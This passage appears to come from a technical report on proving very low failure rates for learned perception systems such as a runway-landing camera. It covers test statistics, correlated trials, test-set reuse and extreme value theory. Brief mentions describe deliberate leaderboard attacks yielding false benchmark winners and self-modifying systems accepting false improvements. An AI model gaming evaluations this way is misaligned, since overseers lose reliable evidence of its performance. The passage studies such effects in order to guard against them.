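Littlewood found the same slowdown in other programs. In the debugging record of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th. This was a 3.6-fold improvement, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Littlewood explains that frequent faults tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing each one helps less. In data from nine IBM software products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about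 once in 5,000 years of operation.

His more serious objection applies at any level of reliability. The last fix may have introduced a new fault, and failures before the fix contain no information about it. Littlewood's conservative answer is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. This rule seems hard to avoid for a learned estimator. Retraining can change most of a network's parameters at once, so the new network may fail on an image that the old one handled correctly.

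If the developers restart the count often enough, one version is likely to pass by chance. Suppose they test 14 versions on 1,000 approaches each, and every version has a failure probability of 0.3 percent. Each has a 5 percent chance of a clean test, so the chance that at least one passes is 51 percent. Anyone who sees only the record of the successful version will think the evidence is stronger than it is. The report on a clean test should therefore include the number of versions that failed before it.

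### The same arithmetic on the road

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in 2016. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) summarizes their finding that it would take hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometers to show that such cars drive better than people. Fatal accidents are rare even among human drivers. Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometers in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometers. By the rule of 3/n, a car would need to drive 750 million kilometers without a death to show at 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers.

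Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how much camera data a direct test of the perception system would require. They start with 250 million to 2.5 billion kilometers per fatal accident and assume one labeled image for every 1 to 10 meters. They multiply by 3 to 9.2 for statistical confidence, and by another 10 to 100 because the public may expect machines to be much safer than people. They also assume that perception errors may account for only a tenth to a half of the total risk. The result is between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion images.

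If each image takes 5 to 90 minutes of human labor and German wages are 9.19 to 15 euros an hour, labeling would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. The upper estimate is about 518,000 trillion euros. The paper acknowledges that several of the inputs are ad hoc assumptions, and better labeling tools could cut the cost a great deal. The landing camera's onboard reference system, for example, needs no human labelers. Cheaper labeling would not reduce the required driving distance, however.

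Robotaxis have since covered distances that no test fleet could. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometers) without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Per million miles, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.29 crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 1.61. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent less frequent, or about 3 where the human rate predicts about 58. The 95% upper confidence bound for a count of 3 is 7.8, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

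The comparison becomes weaker when the company divides the data by city. It reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for three cities, because its cars had none there:

| City | Driverless miles | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

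In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence of an improvement. In Atlanta, the cars could have produced a clean record even if they were more dangerous than human drivers. The data across all the cities are also inconclusive for some types of crash. For example, the cars had 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 13, and Waymo does not mark this difference as statistically significant.

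Deaths are rarer still. Waymo combines them with serious injuries, and according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, it does not yet have enough miles to separate them. The German rate of 4.0 deaths per billion kilometers gives a sense of scale, although it comes from different roads. A fleet with that rate would average 1.7 deaths over 437 million kilometers and would have about a 17 percent chance of having none.

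An independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the result for injuries. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, but the institute cautioned that its sample there was relatively small.

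These figures measure the safety of whole vehicles, not of their state estimators. An estimator can get a distance wrong many times without the car hitting anything, and someone else can hit the car even when every estimate was right. The total also spans a period in which the company could release new software, and under Littlewood's conservative rule the count would restart from zero with each release.

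### What prior beliefs can add

A confidence level isn't the probability that a particular estimator meets its target, although people often read it that way. Even Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95 percent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. To calculate such a chance, an analyst must first choose a *prior*, which states how plausible each value of p was before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior plausibility of each p by its chance of producing a test without failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

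The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean trials, the expected failure probability is 1/(n + 2), so 10,000 clean trials give about one in 10,000. With this prior, the 19-in-20 interpretation is almost exactly right. The chance that the next n trials will also be clean is about one half. For the landing camera, 1,000 clean approaches would give about an even chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and almost no chance that the next ten million will be.

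Engineers can fairly object that a uniform prior is absurd for a carefully designed system, because before the test it gives a 90 percent chance that the system fails in more than one trial out of ten. Proofs, reviews or experience with similar systems may make such failure rates very unlikely. But a complete prior would also require the engineers to say, for instance, how much more plausible a failure rate of one in a million is than one in a hundred million. Few people could defend such numbers, and the result may depend on them.

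In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the analyst then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst result. Bishop and colleagues published work on such conservative claims in 2011. Strigini and Povyakalo combined operating records with evidence that a program contains no faults, and Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to road testing.

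As a worked case, suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that a system never fails and has no opinion about how the other 10 percent is distributed. The worst prior puts all of that 10 percent on a single failure probability, *q*. (Spreading it over several values gives a weighted average of their results, which can't exceed the worst of them.) After n clean trials, the expected failure probability is

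0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ].

With 10,000 trials, a q of one in 1,000 gives an expected failure probability of only 5 in a billion, because a system that bad would almost certainly have failed during the test. A q of one in a million gives 1 in ten million, because such a system would probably pass but would rarely fail afterward. The expected failure probability is highest when q is slightly more than one in 10,000. The assessor is then 96 percent sure that the system never fails, and the expected failure probability is 3.9 in a million, about 25 times lower than the result from the uniform prior after the same test.

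The improvement depends heavily on the initial belief:

| Prior belief that the system never fails | Worst-case expected failure probability after 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach 1 in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4 in a million | 37,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in a million | 390,000 |
| 50% | 28 in a million | 2.8 million |
| 10% | 110 in a million | 11 million |

Without any such belief, the method gives no useful limit, because the worst-case prior could put all its weight on one high failure probability, and no number of trials without failures would change that prior.

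The 1,000 approaches of the running example would not be enough even with the 90 percent belief. They give a worst-case expected failure probability of about 4 in 100,000, roughly 400 times the target. Still, 390,000 approaches without failures are far fewer than 30 million, and a fleet could collect them in service within a few years while the crew relies on other instruments. The two numbers are not directly comparable, however, because the first concerns an expected value and the second an upper bound.

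An expected value can also hide what matters to the operator of a fleet. After 10,000 clean trials, an expected failure probability of 3.9 in a million means a 96 percent chance that the system never fails and a 4 percent chance that it fails about once in 10,000 approaches. In the second case, the fleet would have about a thousand failures over ten million approaches. If the operator instead wants the probability of at least one failure in ten million approaches, the worst prior is different, with q below one in a million. That probability is almost 10 percent, so the 10,000 clean trials have hardly reduced the original doubt.

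### Is the belief justified for a learned estimator?

It is reasonable to believe that some conventional programs are perfect. Butler and Finelli point out that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. If a short program has a precise specification and a mathematical proof that it meets that specification, we can be 90 percent confident that it is perfect and leave the remaining 10 percent for possible mistakes in the proof, the specification or the hardware.

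A learned estimator usually cannot be proved correct because it has no complete specification. Its errors vary continuously with the image, and nobody expects a camera network to be right for every combination of glare, rain and worn paint. A failure is an error that the runtime monitor does not detect, so an assessor could instead believe that the estimator and monitor never fail together. Supporting that belief would require evidence that the monitor catches every dangerous error, which is just as hard to obtain.

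The certified networks of Santa Cruz and Shoukry offer a better basis, because the doubt is then about whether real images fit the geometric model behind the proof. An assessor might be 90 percent sure that they do for a clean, well-marked runway in good light, but probably not for a wide operating domain. The certificate would also have to cover the exact network in use.

The assessor might more easily defend a weaker belief, such as being 90 percent sure that the failure probability is at or below the target of one in ten million. After 10,000 trials without failure, this belief raises the worst-case result only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.0 in a million. With more trials, the result approaches one in ten million from above but never reaches it. To demonstrate the target, the assessor would therefore have to start with a belief in a stricter bound.

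That belief also has to come from evidence other than the clean trials. If a team becomes 90 percent confident because its first 1,000 approaches went well, and then enters those approaches into the formula, it counts them twice.

A record of similar estimators would be independent evidence. If an assessor starts with no opinion about what share of such estimators meet the target, the ninth has a 90 percent chance of meeting it only if all eight before it did. This follows from the same rule that gave 1/(n + 2) for the expected failure probability, with estimators in place of approaches. But the assessor would first need to know that the eight met the target, and showing this by testing alone takes about 30 million failure-free approaches for each of the eight.

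## When is a large test set smaller than it looks?

The landing test covered 1,000 approaches and produced 1.8 million frames. A developer who treats every frame as an independent trial can divide 3 by 1.8 million and report, at 95 percent confidence, that at most 1.7 frames in a million fail. That bound is far too optimistic because neighboring frames of an approach are nearly identical.

Consecutive camera frames, taken a thirtieth of a second apart, show the same runway through the same haze, with the same sun and the same raindrop on the lens. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Berk and colleagues describe this pattern in car sensors, where a low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can spoil many measurement cycles in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests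 in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, point out that conventional software can also fail repeatedly on a series of similar inputs, because the inputs that make a program fail can lie close together.

### What a frame is worth

The correlation ρ measures how strongly failures within an approach go together. If each frame fails with probability *p*, then for two frames of the same approach

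ρ = [P(second fails, given that the first fails) − p] / (1 − p).

When failures are rare, ρ is close to the chance that the second frame in a pair fails if the first does. Berk and colleagues derive this for pairs of sensors, and the same algebra applies to pairs of frames. A ρ of 0 means the frames are independent, and a ρ of 1 means all frames in an approach fail or succeed together.

With *m* frames in each approach, *n* frames in total are worth about

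n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. This is the *effective sample size*. For the landing camera, m is 1,800. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 900.5, so the 1.8 million frames are worth about 2,000 independent ones. The bound is then about 1.5 failures in 1,000 frames, 900 times worse than the first figure.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it gives only an approximate bound for a test without failures, but a simple case leads to the same number. Suppose that a few approaches are bad and that half the frames fail in each of them. A thousand approaches without failures limit the share of bad approaches to about 0.3 percent, and so limit the share of failing frames to half that, or 0.15 percent. A faster camera would hardly lower this limit. At 60 frames a second, the test would produce 3.6 million frames, but they would still be worth only about 2,000 independent ones.

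The developers cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every frame has the same outcome and the formula for the correlation gives zero divided by zero, so they have to argue for a value. The correlation of ordinary errors may understate ρ, because small errors may come from pixel noise that changes with every frame, while a failure may come from a misread runway that persists for a minute. Failures of earlier versions are a better guide if their causes were similar to those expected in the current version.

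Without a good argument for a lower ρ, the safe choice is 1, which counts each approach as one frame and gives a bound of 0.3 percent. The bound per approach is also 0.3 percent and doesn't require a value for ρ, which is a strong reason to set the target per approach.

### Approaches that share a cause

Approaches to the same airport can be correlated too. The airport may have unusual markings or a bright road beside the runway, and an estimator that fails there once is likely to fail there again. The same formula applies, with airports as the groups. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 between approaches to the same airport.

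| Test of 1,000 clean approaches | Effective number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 airports, 100 approaches each | 92 | 3.2% |
| 100 airports, 10 approaches each | 526 | 0.57% |
| 1,000 airports, 1 approach each | 1,000 | 0.30% |

These bounds apply to airports in general. If the aircraft will land only at the ten airports in the test, the developers have sampled all of them, and having many test samples from the same airport no longer weakens the evidence in this way.

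Approaches flown by the same aircraft also form a group. Suppose one camera installation in 20 has a fitting error that makes the camera unreliable. If two aircraft fly all 1,000 approaches, there is a 90 percent chance that neither has the fault. Seasons are harder to sample because a test program may last only one or two years. Salako and Zhao note that bad weather can be more likely at certain times of year and along certain flight paths.

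Salako and Zhao use a model in which the trial after a failure also fails with probability λ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. An estimator that fails in 0.3 percent of approaches then has a 74 percent chance of completing 1,000 approaches without a failure, compared with 5 percent if failures were independent. After 1,000 failure-free approaches, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 2.9 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

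In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every trial has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99 percent chance of completing a test with no failures, however long the test lasts. The causes Salako and Zhao have in mind are ordinary: the test cases may all be too easy, or the check that should detect failures may be faulty.

Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that when trials may be correlated, a growing record of clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. A system with a small but real failure probability should fail sooner or later if the trials are independent. If it never does, it becomes more plausible that the trials are all alike. A few isolated failures can even help, because they show that the trials differ and that the test can detect a failure.

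Confidence does not collapse if the system may be perfect. By the formula, an assessor who initially assigns 70 percent probability to perfection and 5 percent to positive correlation can reach at most about 93 percent confidence. For a learned estimator, however, perfection is hard to defend. These are worst-case results, and 1,000 approaches are far too few for the decline in confidence to matter at the landing target. In practice, assessors should check the test itself, for example by feeding deliberately wrong estimates into the scoring software.

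### Bounds for fog at night

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 approaches took place in fog at night, and the estimator failed in none of them. The upper bound on the failure rate in those conditions is 13.9 percent, so the estimator could fail in about one foggy night approach out of seven. That rate is compatible with the overall bound of 0.3 percent, because foggy night approaches are only 2 percent of the test and would add 0.28 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

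Claims about many conditions require still more data. To be 95 percent confident that ten such bounds all hold, the developers can compute each at 99.5 percent confidence. The numerator in 3/n then becomes 5.3, and the bound for fog at night rises to 23 percent. Six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations, which leaves about 16 approaches for each.

In *stratified sampling*, the developers choose how many approaches to fly in each condition instead of leaving the mix to chance. They can then reweight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. The table compares the original test with one that has 300 of its 1,000 approaches in fog at night. The overall bound is the highest weighted failure rate at which the test would still have a 5 percent chance of producing no failures.

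| | 20 approaches in fog at night | 300 approaches in fog at night |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for fog at night | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| Overall bound if fog at night is 2% of service | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| Overall bound if it is 10% of service | 1.4% | 0.38% |

The stratified test is slightly less precise overall but gives a much better bound in fog. It also depends less on the weather forecast. The original test loses most of its value if fog at night is five times as common as expected.

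The frequencies used for reweighting vary between regions, as Berk and colleagues acknowledge for rain. In their worked example, they plan 19.2 million hours of driving to show that a car sensor makes at most one safety-relevant error in ten million hours. They divide the driving according to the weather in one region, so snow gets 5 percent, or 960,000 hours. If no safety-relevant errors occur in the whole test, the same calculation shows only that the error rate in snow is at most 20 times the target.

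Someone also has to decide which conditions need their own group. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for the regulator, examines tools for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tested tools measured either property directly, and all needed expert analysis. The project recommends starting from a defined operating domain and using the trained model's behavior to find further gaps.

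### Using the same test twice

A test set loses value when developers use its results to change the estimator. Suppose failures have 1,000 separate causes, each affecting one approach in 300,000. The total failure probability is about 0.333 percent, and a test of 1,000 approaches reveals three causes. The developers add the three failed recordings to the training data, and the retrained network passes all 1,000. The usual formula then gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent, but 997 causes remain and the real failure probability is still 0.332 percent. A fresh set of 1,000 approaches would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one failure.

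According to Salako and Zhao, engineers typically fix a nuclear protection system after it fails, then resume testing with a new sequence of demands.

Test results can mislead even if nobody trains on the test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. They selected attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and test sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63 percent on the same test set of 10,000 points.

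This is called *adaptive* data analysis because each question depends on earlier answers. If analysts fix their questions in advance, the data they need grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions. For adaptive questions, the method in the same group's earlier *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) needs data that grow with the square root of that number, which is close to the best any efficient method can achieve. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles the data needed for fixed questions but multiplies the data this method needs for adaptive ones by ten.

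Dwork and colleagues also propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which lets the analyst use the test set only through a program. If the training and test results are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise the program returns a value with random noise, which it can do only a limited number of times. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result. However, its tolerance there was 0.01, or 100,000 times the landing camera's target, so it would be too coarse to measure such rare failures.

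Ordinary reuse has done less harm than this theory might suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. Existing classifiers were less accurate on the new tests than on the old ones, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But each point of improvement on the old tests corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. If overuse of the old tests had caused the drop in accuracy, the newest models should have shown little improvement over earlier ones on the new tests.

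Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched the new images to the old ones (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

In the most direct experiment, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing training settings on validation data with choosing them on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same result in almost half the runs.

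These findings concern average accuracy and provide little reassurance about rare failures. Suppose developers choose the one version of an estimator that happens to pass all 1,000 test approaches, although its true failure probability is 0.3 percent. The test overstates the estimator's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, an error that variation between runs could easily hide. For the landing camera, however, those 0.3 points are the entire failure probability that the test is supposed to measure.

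Reusing a test set is riskier when it gives developers detailed feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes attacks on four language-model benchmarks that used information a leaderboard might release. When the feedback concerned only a new best overall score, the attack produced a false winner in 48.5 percent of trials on average. When the feedback gave per-task results for any model that no earlier model had beaten on every task, the rate was 95.2 percent. These attacks were deliberate, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development produces false winners. But a landing test that reports results by weather, runway and time of day also gives detailed feedback. Developers need those results to calculate the subgroup bounds, so they should expect to need new test data sooner.

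Automated development can also go through many more rounds. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares systems that modify themselves according to benchmark scores. One method accepted 71 false improvements even with an evaluation set of 10,000 items.

### What survives retraining

Under Littlewood's conservative rule, the failure-free record restarts from zero after each change. Some of the earlier work remains useful, such as measurements of the reference system's errors and estimates of how often fog occurs. The developers can also replay untouched recordings through the new network, provided the old network did not steer the aircraft. If it did, the new network might have flown a different path and seen different images.

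The old version's record can support the new one if there is reason to think the new one is no worse. Salako and Zhao mention several studies of such arguments. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the old version's failure probability is below 0.3 percent, and 90 percent sure that the new version is at least as good. The assessor can then be at least 85 percent sure that the new version's failure probability is also below 0.3 percent. More flights with the old version cannot raise this lower bound above 90 percent.

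Comparing the two versions directly provides better evidence. Suppose the old version's error never exceeded 4.5 meters in 1,000 approaches. The developers then run both versions on 100,000 independent service recordings that neither was trained on, and the estimates never differ by more than 0.5 meters. For the new version to be wrong by more than 5 meters, either the old one must be wrong by more than 4.5 meters or the two must differ by more than 0.5. The 95 percent upper bounds on how often these happen are 0.3 percent and 0.003 percent. The new version's error therefore exceeds 5 meters at most 0.303 percent of the time, with at least 90 percent confidence because each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. This comparison needs no ground truth for the service recordings. However, developers usually retrain a network to change its behavior, so they will probably find disagreements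 and have to investigate them.

### Keeping a test valid

A valid test starts with a locked model. The developers record a digital fingerprint of the network's parameters so that anyone can check whether the tested version is the one in the aircraft. The lock should also cover the image-processing code and the runtime monitor, because changing either can create new failures.

The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the verification data. That team should also keep the data sealed and run the test. If it tells the developers only "pass" or "fail", they can test several versions on the same data, which only moderately weakens the bound on the failure rate. Suppose they may submit up to five versions and must stop at the first pass, so that before each new submission they know only that the earlier ones failed. Dwork and colleagues show why such short answers reveal little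 about the data. Testing each version at 99 percent confidence keeps the total risk of a wrong pass at or below 5 percent. With 1,000 approaches and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3 to 0.46 percent. Once the developers see which approaches failed, this calculation no longer applies and they need new data.

The test plan should state the unit of analysis, which for the landing camera is the approach, and identify groups of approaches that share an airport, aircraft or season. It should also set the length of the test in advance. Berk and colleagues warn that the result is biased if the team looks at the errors before deciding when to stop.

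Rules for excluding data need to match what happens in service. Suppose a team flies 1,050 approaches and excludes 50 because water covered the lens. The other 1,000 support a claim only about approaches with a clear lens. That may be acceptable if the aircraft can detect the water and withhold the estimate, but otherwise the 50 approaches belong in the test.

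## Can the size of rare errors be extrapolated from common ones?

Counting failures discards most of what a test records, because a near miss counts the same as an almost perfect approach. Developers can instead fit a curve to the sizes of the errors and use it to estimate the probability of an error larger than any in the test. But many curves fit the observed errors about equally well and give different probabilities for larger ones.

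The Gaussian curve is the usual first choice. Suppose 99.99 percent of an estimator's errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and the other 0.01 percent follow one with a standard deviation of 10 meters. The variance of the whole is

0.9999 × 1² + 0.0001 × 10² ≈ 1.01,

so a Gaussian fitted to all the errors has a standard deviation of 1.005 meters. It puts errors above 5 meters at about 6.5 in 10 million. The true figure is about 6 in 100,000, almost a hundred times higher, and nearly all of these errors come from the rare source. Ten thousand independent samples contain no error above 5 meters about 54 percent of the time, and the developers would then have little reason to doubt the fit.

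### Fitting only the tail

A Gaussian fit estimates rare errors poorly because the thousands of ordinary errors determine the curve. *Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, uses only the largest observations. Åsljung's *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) illustrates it with a coastal barrier. Engineers may have ten years of sea-level records but need a barrier that will hold for a hundred years, so they fit a curve to the highest recorded levels and extend it.

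In the *peaks-over-threshold* method, the analyst picks a threshold *u* and keeps only the errors above it. For a wide range of distributions, the part above a high enough threshold approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*, whatever the rest looks like. (The central limit theorem plays a similar role for averages, which tend toward a Gaussian.) The probability of an error larger than *y* is then about

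P(error > u) × [1 + ξ(y − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and each extra meter divides the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail falls more slowly and very large errors remain possible. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u + σ/|ξ|, and no larger error can occur.

The shape parameter matters most and is hard to estimate. Suppose the developers score each of their 1,000 approaches by its largest error. Fifty exceed a threshold of 2 meters, and the worst reaches 3.8 meters. The best fit has a shape of 0 and a scale of 0.40 meters. With only 50 values, the standard error of the shape is about 0.14, so all the fits in the table are compatible with the data.

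| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Probability of an error above 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.48 m | zero (the tail ends at 4.4 m) |
| −0.1 | 0.44 m | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 0 | 0.40 m | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 m | 1 in 8,600 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 m | 1 in 3,900 |

At 3 meters, the same five fits all give a probability between 0.34 and 0.44 percent. They diverge only when extrapolated beyond the data, which is why confidence intervals in extreme value theory widen with distance from the data. An approximate 95 percent upper bound on the probability of an error above 5 meters is 1 in 2,000. This is about a sixth of the 0.3 percent obtained by counting failures, but still 5,000 times the target.

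The analyst also has to choose the threshold. A low threshold keeps more data but lets ordinary errors influence the fit, while a high one leaves few values to fit. The usual advice is to take the lowest threshold above which the estimated shape stops changing. Åsljung says in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2022) that this threshold can be difficult to find and that finding it often relies on experience.

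### From near-collisions to collisions

The best-documented application to driving is a Swedish project that tried to predict how often cars crash from how often they nearly crash. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) report its results in *TRUST-ME*. For each moment of a drive, they computed the brake threat number, the share of the car's braking capacity needed to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. When this number reaches 1, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

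Test drivers covered about 250,000 kilometers, mostly in Germany and Sweden, and produced about 130,000 peaks in the brake threat number. Three thresholds gave a reasonably stable shape:

| Threshold | Estimated distance between rear-end collisions |
|---|---|
| 0.206 | 1.5 million km |
| 0.26 | 5.7 million km |
| 0.351 | over 10 billion km |

The estimates from the same drives thus differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The middle estimate came closest to the rate in crash statistics. Its lower limit, at 95 percent confidence, was 830,000 kilometers between collisions. To show that by counting collisions, the drivers would have needed to drive about 2.5 million kilometers without one, ten times what they drove. So the method saves a lot of driving if the fit is right. But a new system has no crash statistics to help choose the threshold, and in this case the estimate closest to those statistics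 may not be the best. Nilsson and colleagues point out that trained and rested test drivers should crash less often than average, and that the fit with the highest threshold matched the most extreme peaks rather well.

The data may contain two distributions, one for moderate situations and one for serious ones, in which drivers behave differently. The method also covers only causes that affect the threat measure. Late detection of an obstacle would sometimes raise the brake threat number, but the failure of one control unit with a working backup would not.

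The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. On an earlier data set of 21,000 kilometers, they fitted tails to the brake threat number and to time to collision, the seconds until impact at constant speeds. The shape parameter was positive for the first measure and negative for the second, although both described the same drives. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) confirm that the measure strongly affects the conclusions. They found that measuring closeness to an unavoidable collision works better than measuring closeness to the collision itself.

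Later work uses the same approach and has the same problems. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists as weaknesses that these estimates depend on the measure and on the analyst's choices. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applies the brake threat number to field data from Volvo Cars and selects the threshold by optimizing several criteria at once. Selecting the threshold automatically makes the choice easier to repeat and harder to manipulate, but it can't show that the tail continues in the same way beyond the data.

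A further gap for state estimators is that Nilsson and colleagues checked the 1,400 most extreme peaks against video and removed those that came from errors in the data. This was reasonable for a study of driving, but validating the sensors would require those peaks. One student thesis, *Risk Estimation for Perception Failures in Automated Driving*, studies perception directly by fitting extreme value models to the incorrect detections of an object detector in a driving simulator.

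### Prediction intervals beyond the data

Extreme value theory can also extend *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out data to put an interval around each new estimate. The ordinary version cannot give a useful interval at very high confidence. With 1,000 held-out errors, the interval must be infinitely wide if the allowed failure rate is below 1 in 1,001, because the bound would have to lie beyond the largest observed error and the method cannot estimate how far.

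*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) estimates the size of errors too rare to appear in the held-out data. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 5 percent of the held-out scores, which measure how far each true value lay above its prediction. To set the prediction interval, it uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the required error size instead of the best estimate. If the prediction interval may miss the true value once in 10,000 cases, for example, half of that allowance covers errors larger than the estimated size and the other half covers the chance that the estimate is too low.

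The simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 held-out values and target failure rates from one in 1,000 down to one in 100,000. Intervals based on the best estimate alone were often too narrow. The most cautious version met its target in every scenario when the underlying predictions were exact. With a neural network's predictions, it fell slightly short in only one scenario, which had the one-in-100,000 target and the largest sample. With 1,000 values, only 50 of which enter the fit, the calculation for the one-in-100,000 target failed numerically in up to 85 percent of runs, although changing the threshold slightly often helped.

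They then forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At 99.99 percent confidence, the method gave finite intervals that met the target with every prediction model they tried. However, only 1.4 days in the test period would be expected to exceed such an interval, so the test can't measure the failure rate precisely. They also left out all data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift, and developers can't leave out such periods when an estimator is in service.

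The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the method's guarantee as dependent on assumptions and asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as the amount of data grows. The most ambitious simulation extrapolated a factor of 100 beyond its data, whereas going from 1,000 approaches to one failure in ten million requires a factor of 10,000.

### How satellite navigation bounds rare errors

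Engineers in satellite navigation address the same problem by looking for a simple curve that is certain to overstate the probability of large errors, rather than trying to find the true tail.

While the aircraft is flying, nobody knows the position error, so the receiver computes a *protection level*. This is a distance that the error should exceed without a warning no more often than the allowed integrity risk. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the receiver declares the position unusable. For a risk of one in ten million, a simple version is

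protection level = 5.33 × √(s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + …).

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of a Gaussian that bounds the error in the measured distance to the first satellite, and s₁ is the effect of that error on the position. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million cases. If the square root is 0.8 meters, the protection level is 4.3 meters, which is within an alert limit of 5 meters, so the aircraft can use the position. If the engineers enlarge every standard deviation by 20 percent to be safe, the protection level rises to 5.1 meters and the system becomes unavailable. Engineers therefore look for bounds that are safe but not much wider than necessary.

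Real distance errors can be biased, lopsided or heavy-tailed. Engineers replace their distribution with an *overbound*, a Gaussian wide enough to give large errors at least their true probability. Matching the two distributions only at the level engineers care about, one in ten million, may not be enough, because a position combines several distance measurements and a bound that holds at that level for each error may not hold for their sum.

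Suppose a distance error is practically zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise falls anywhere between −5 and +5 meters with equal probability. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.94 meters exceeds 5 meters once in ten million cases, so it covers the largest single error at that probability, but it does not cover the sum of two independent errors. It puts the one-in-ten-million limit for the sum at 7.1 meters, and the real sum exceeds that about 9 times in a million, or almost 90 times too often. This happens because the Gaussian underestimates how often errors of 3 or 4 meters occur, and two errors of about that size can add up to more than 7.1 meters. A Gaussian that bounds the error at every size needs a standard deviation of about 1.4 meters. Its limit for the sum is about 10.5 meters, which the real sum cannot exceed because its maximum is 10 meters.

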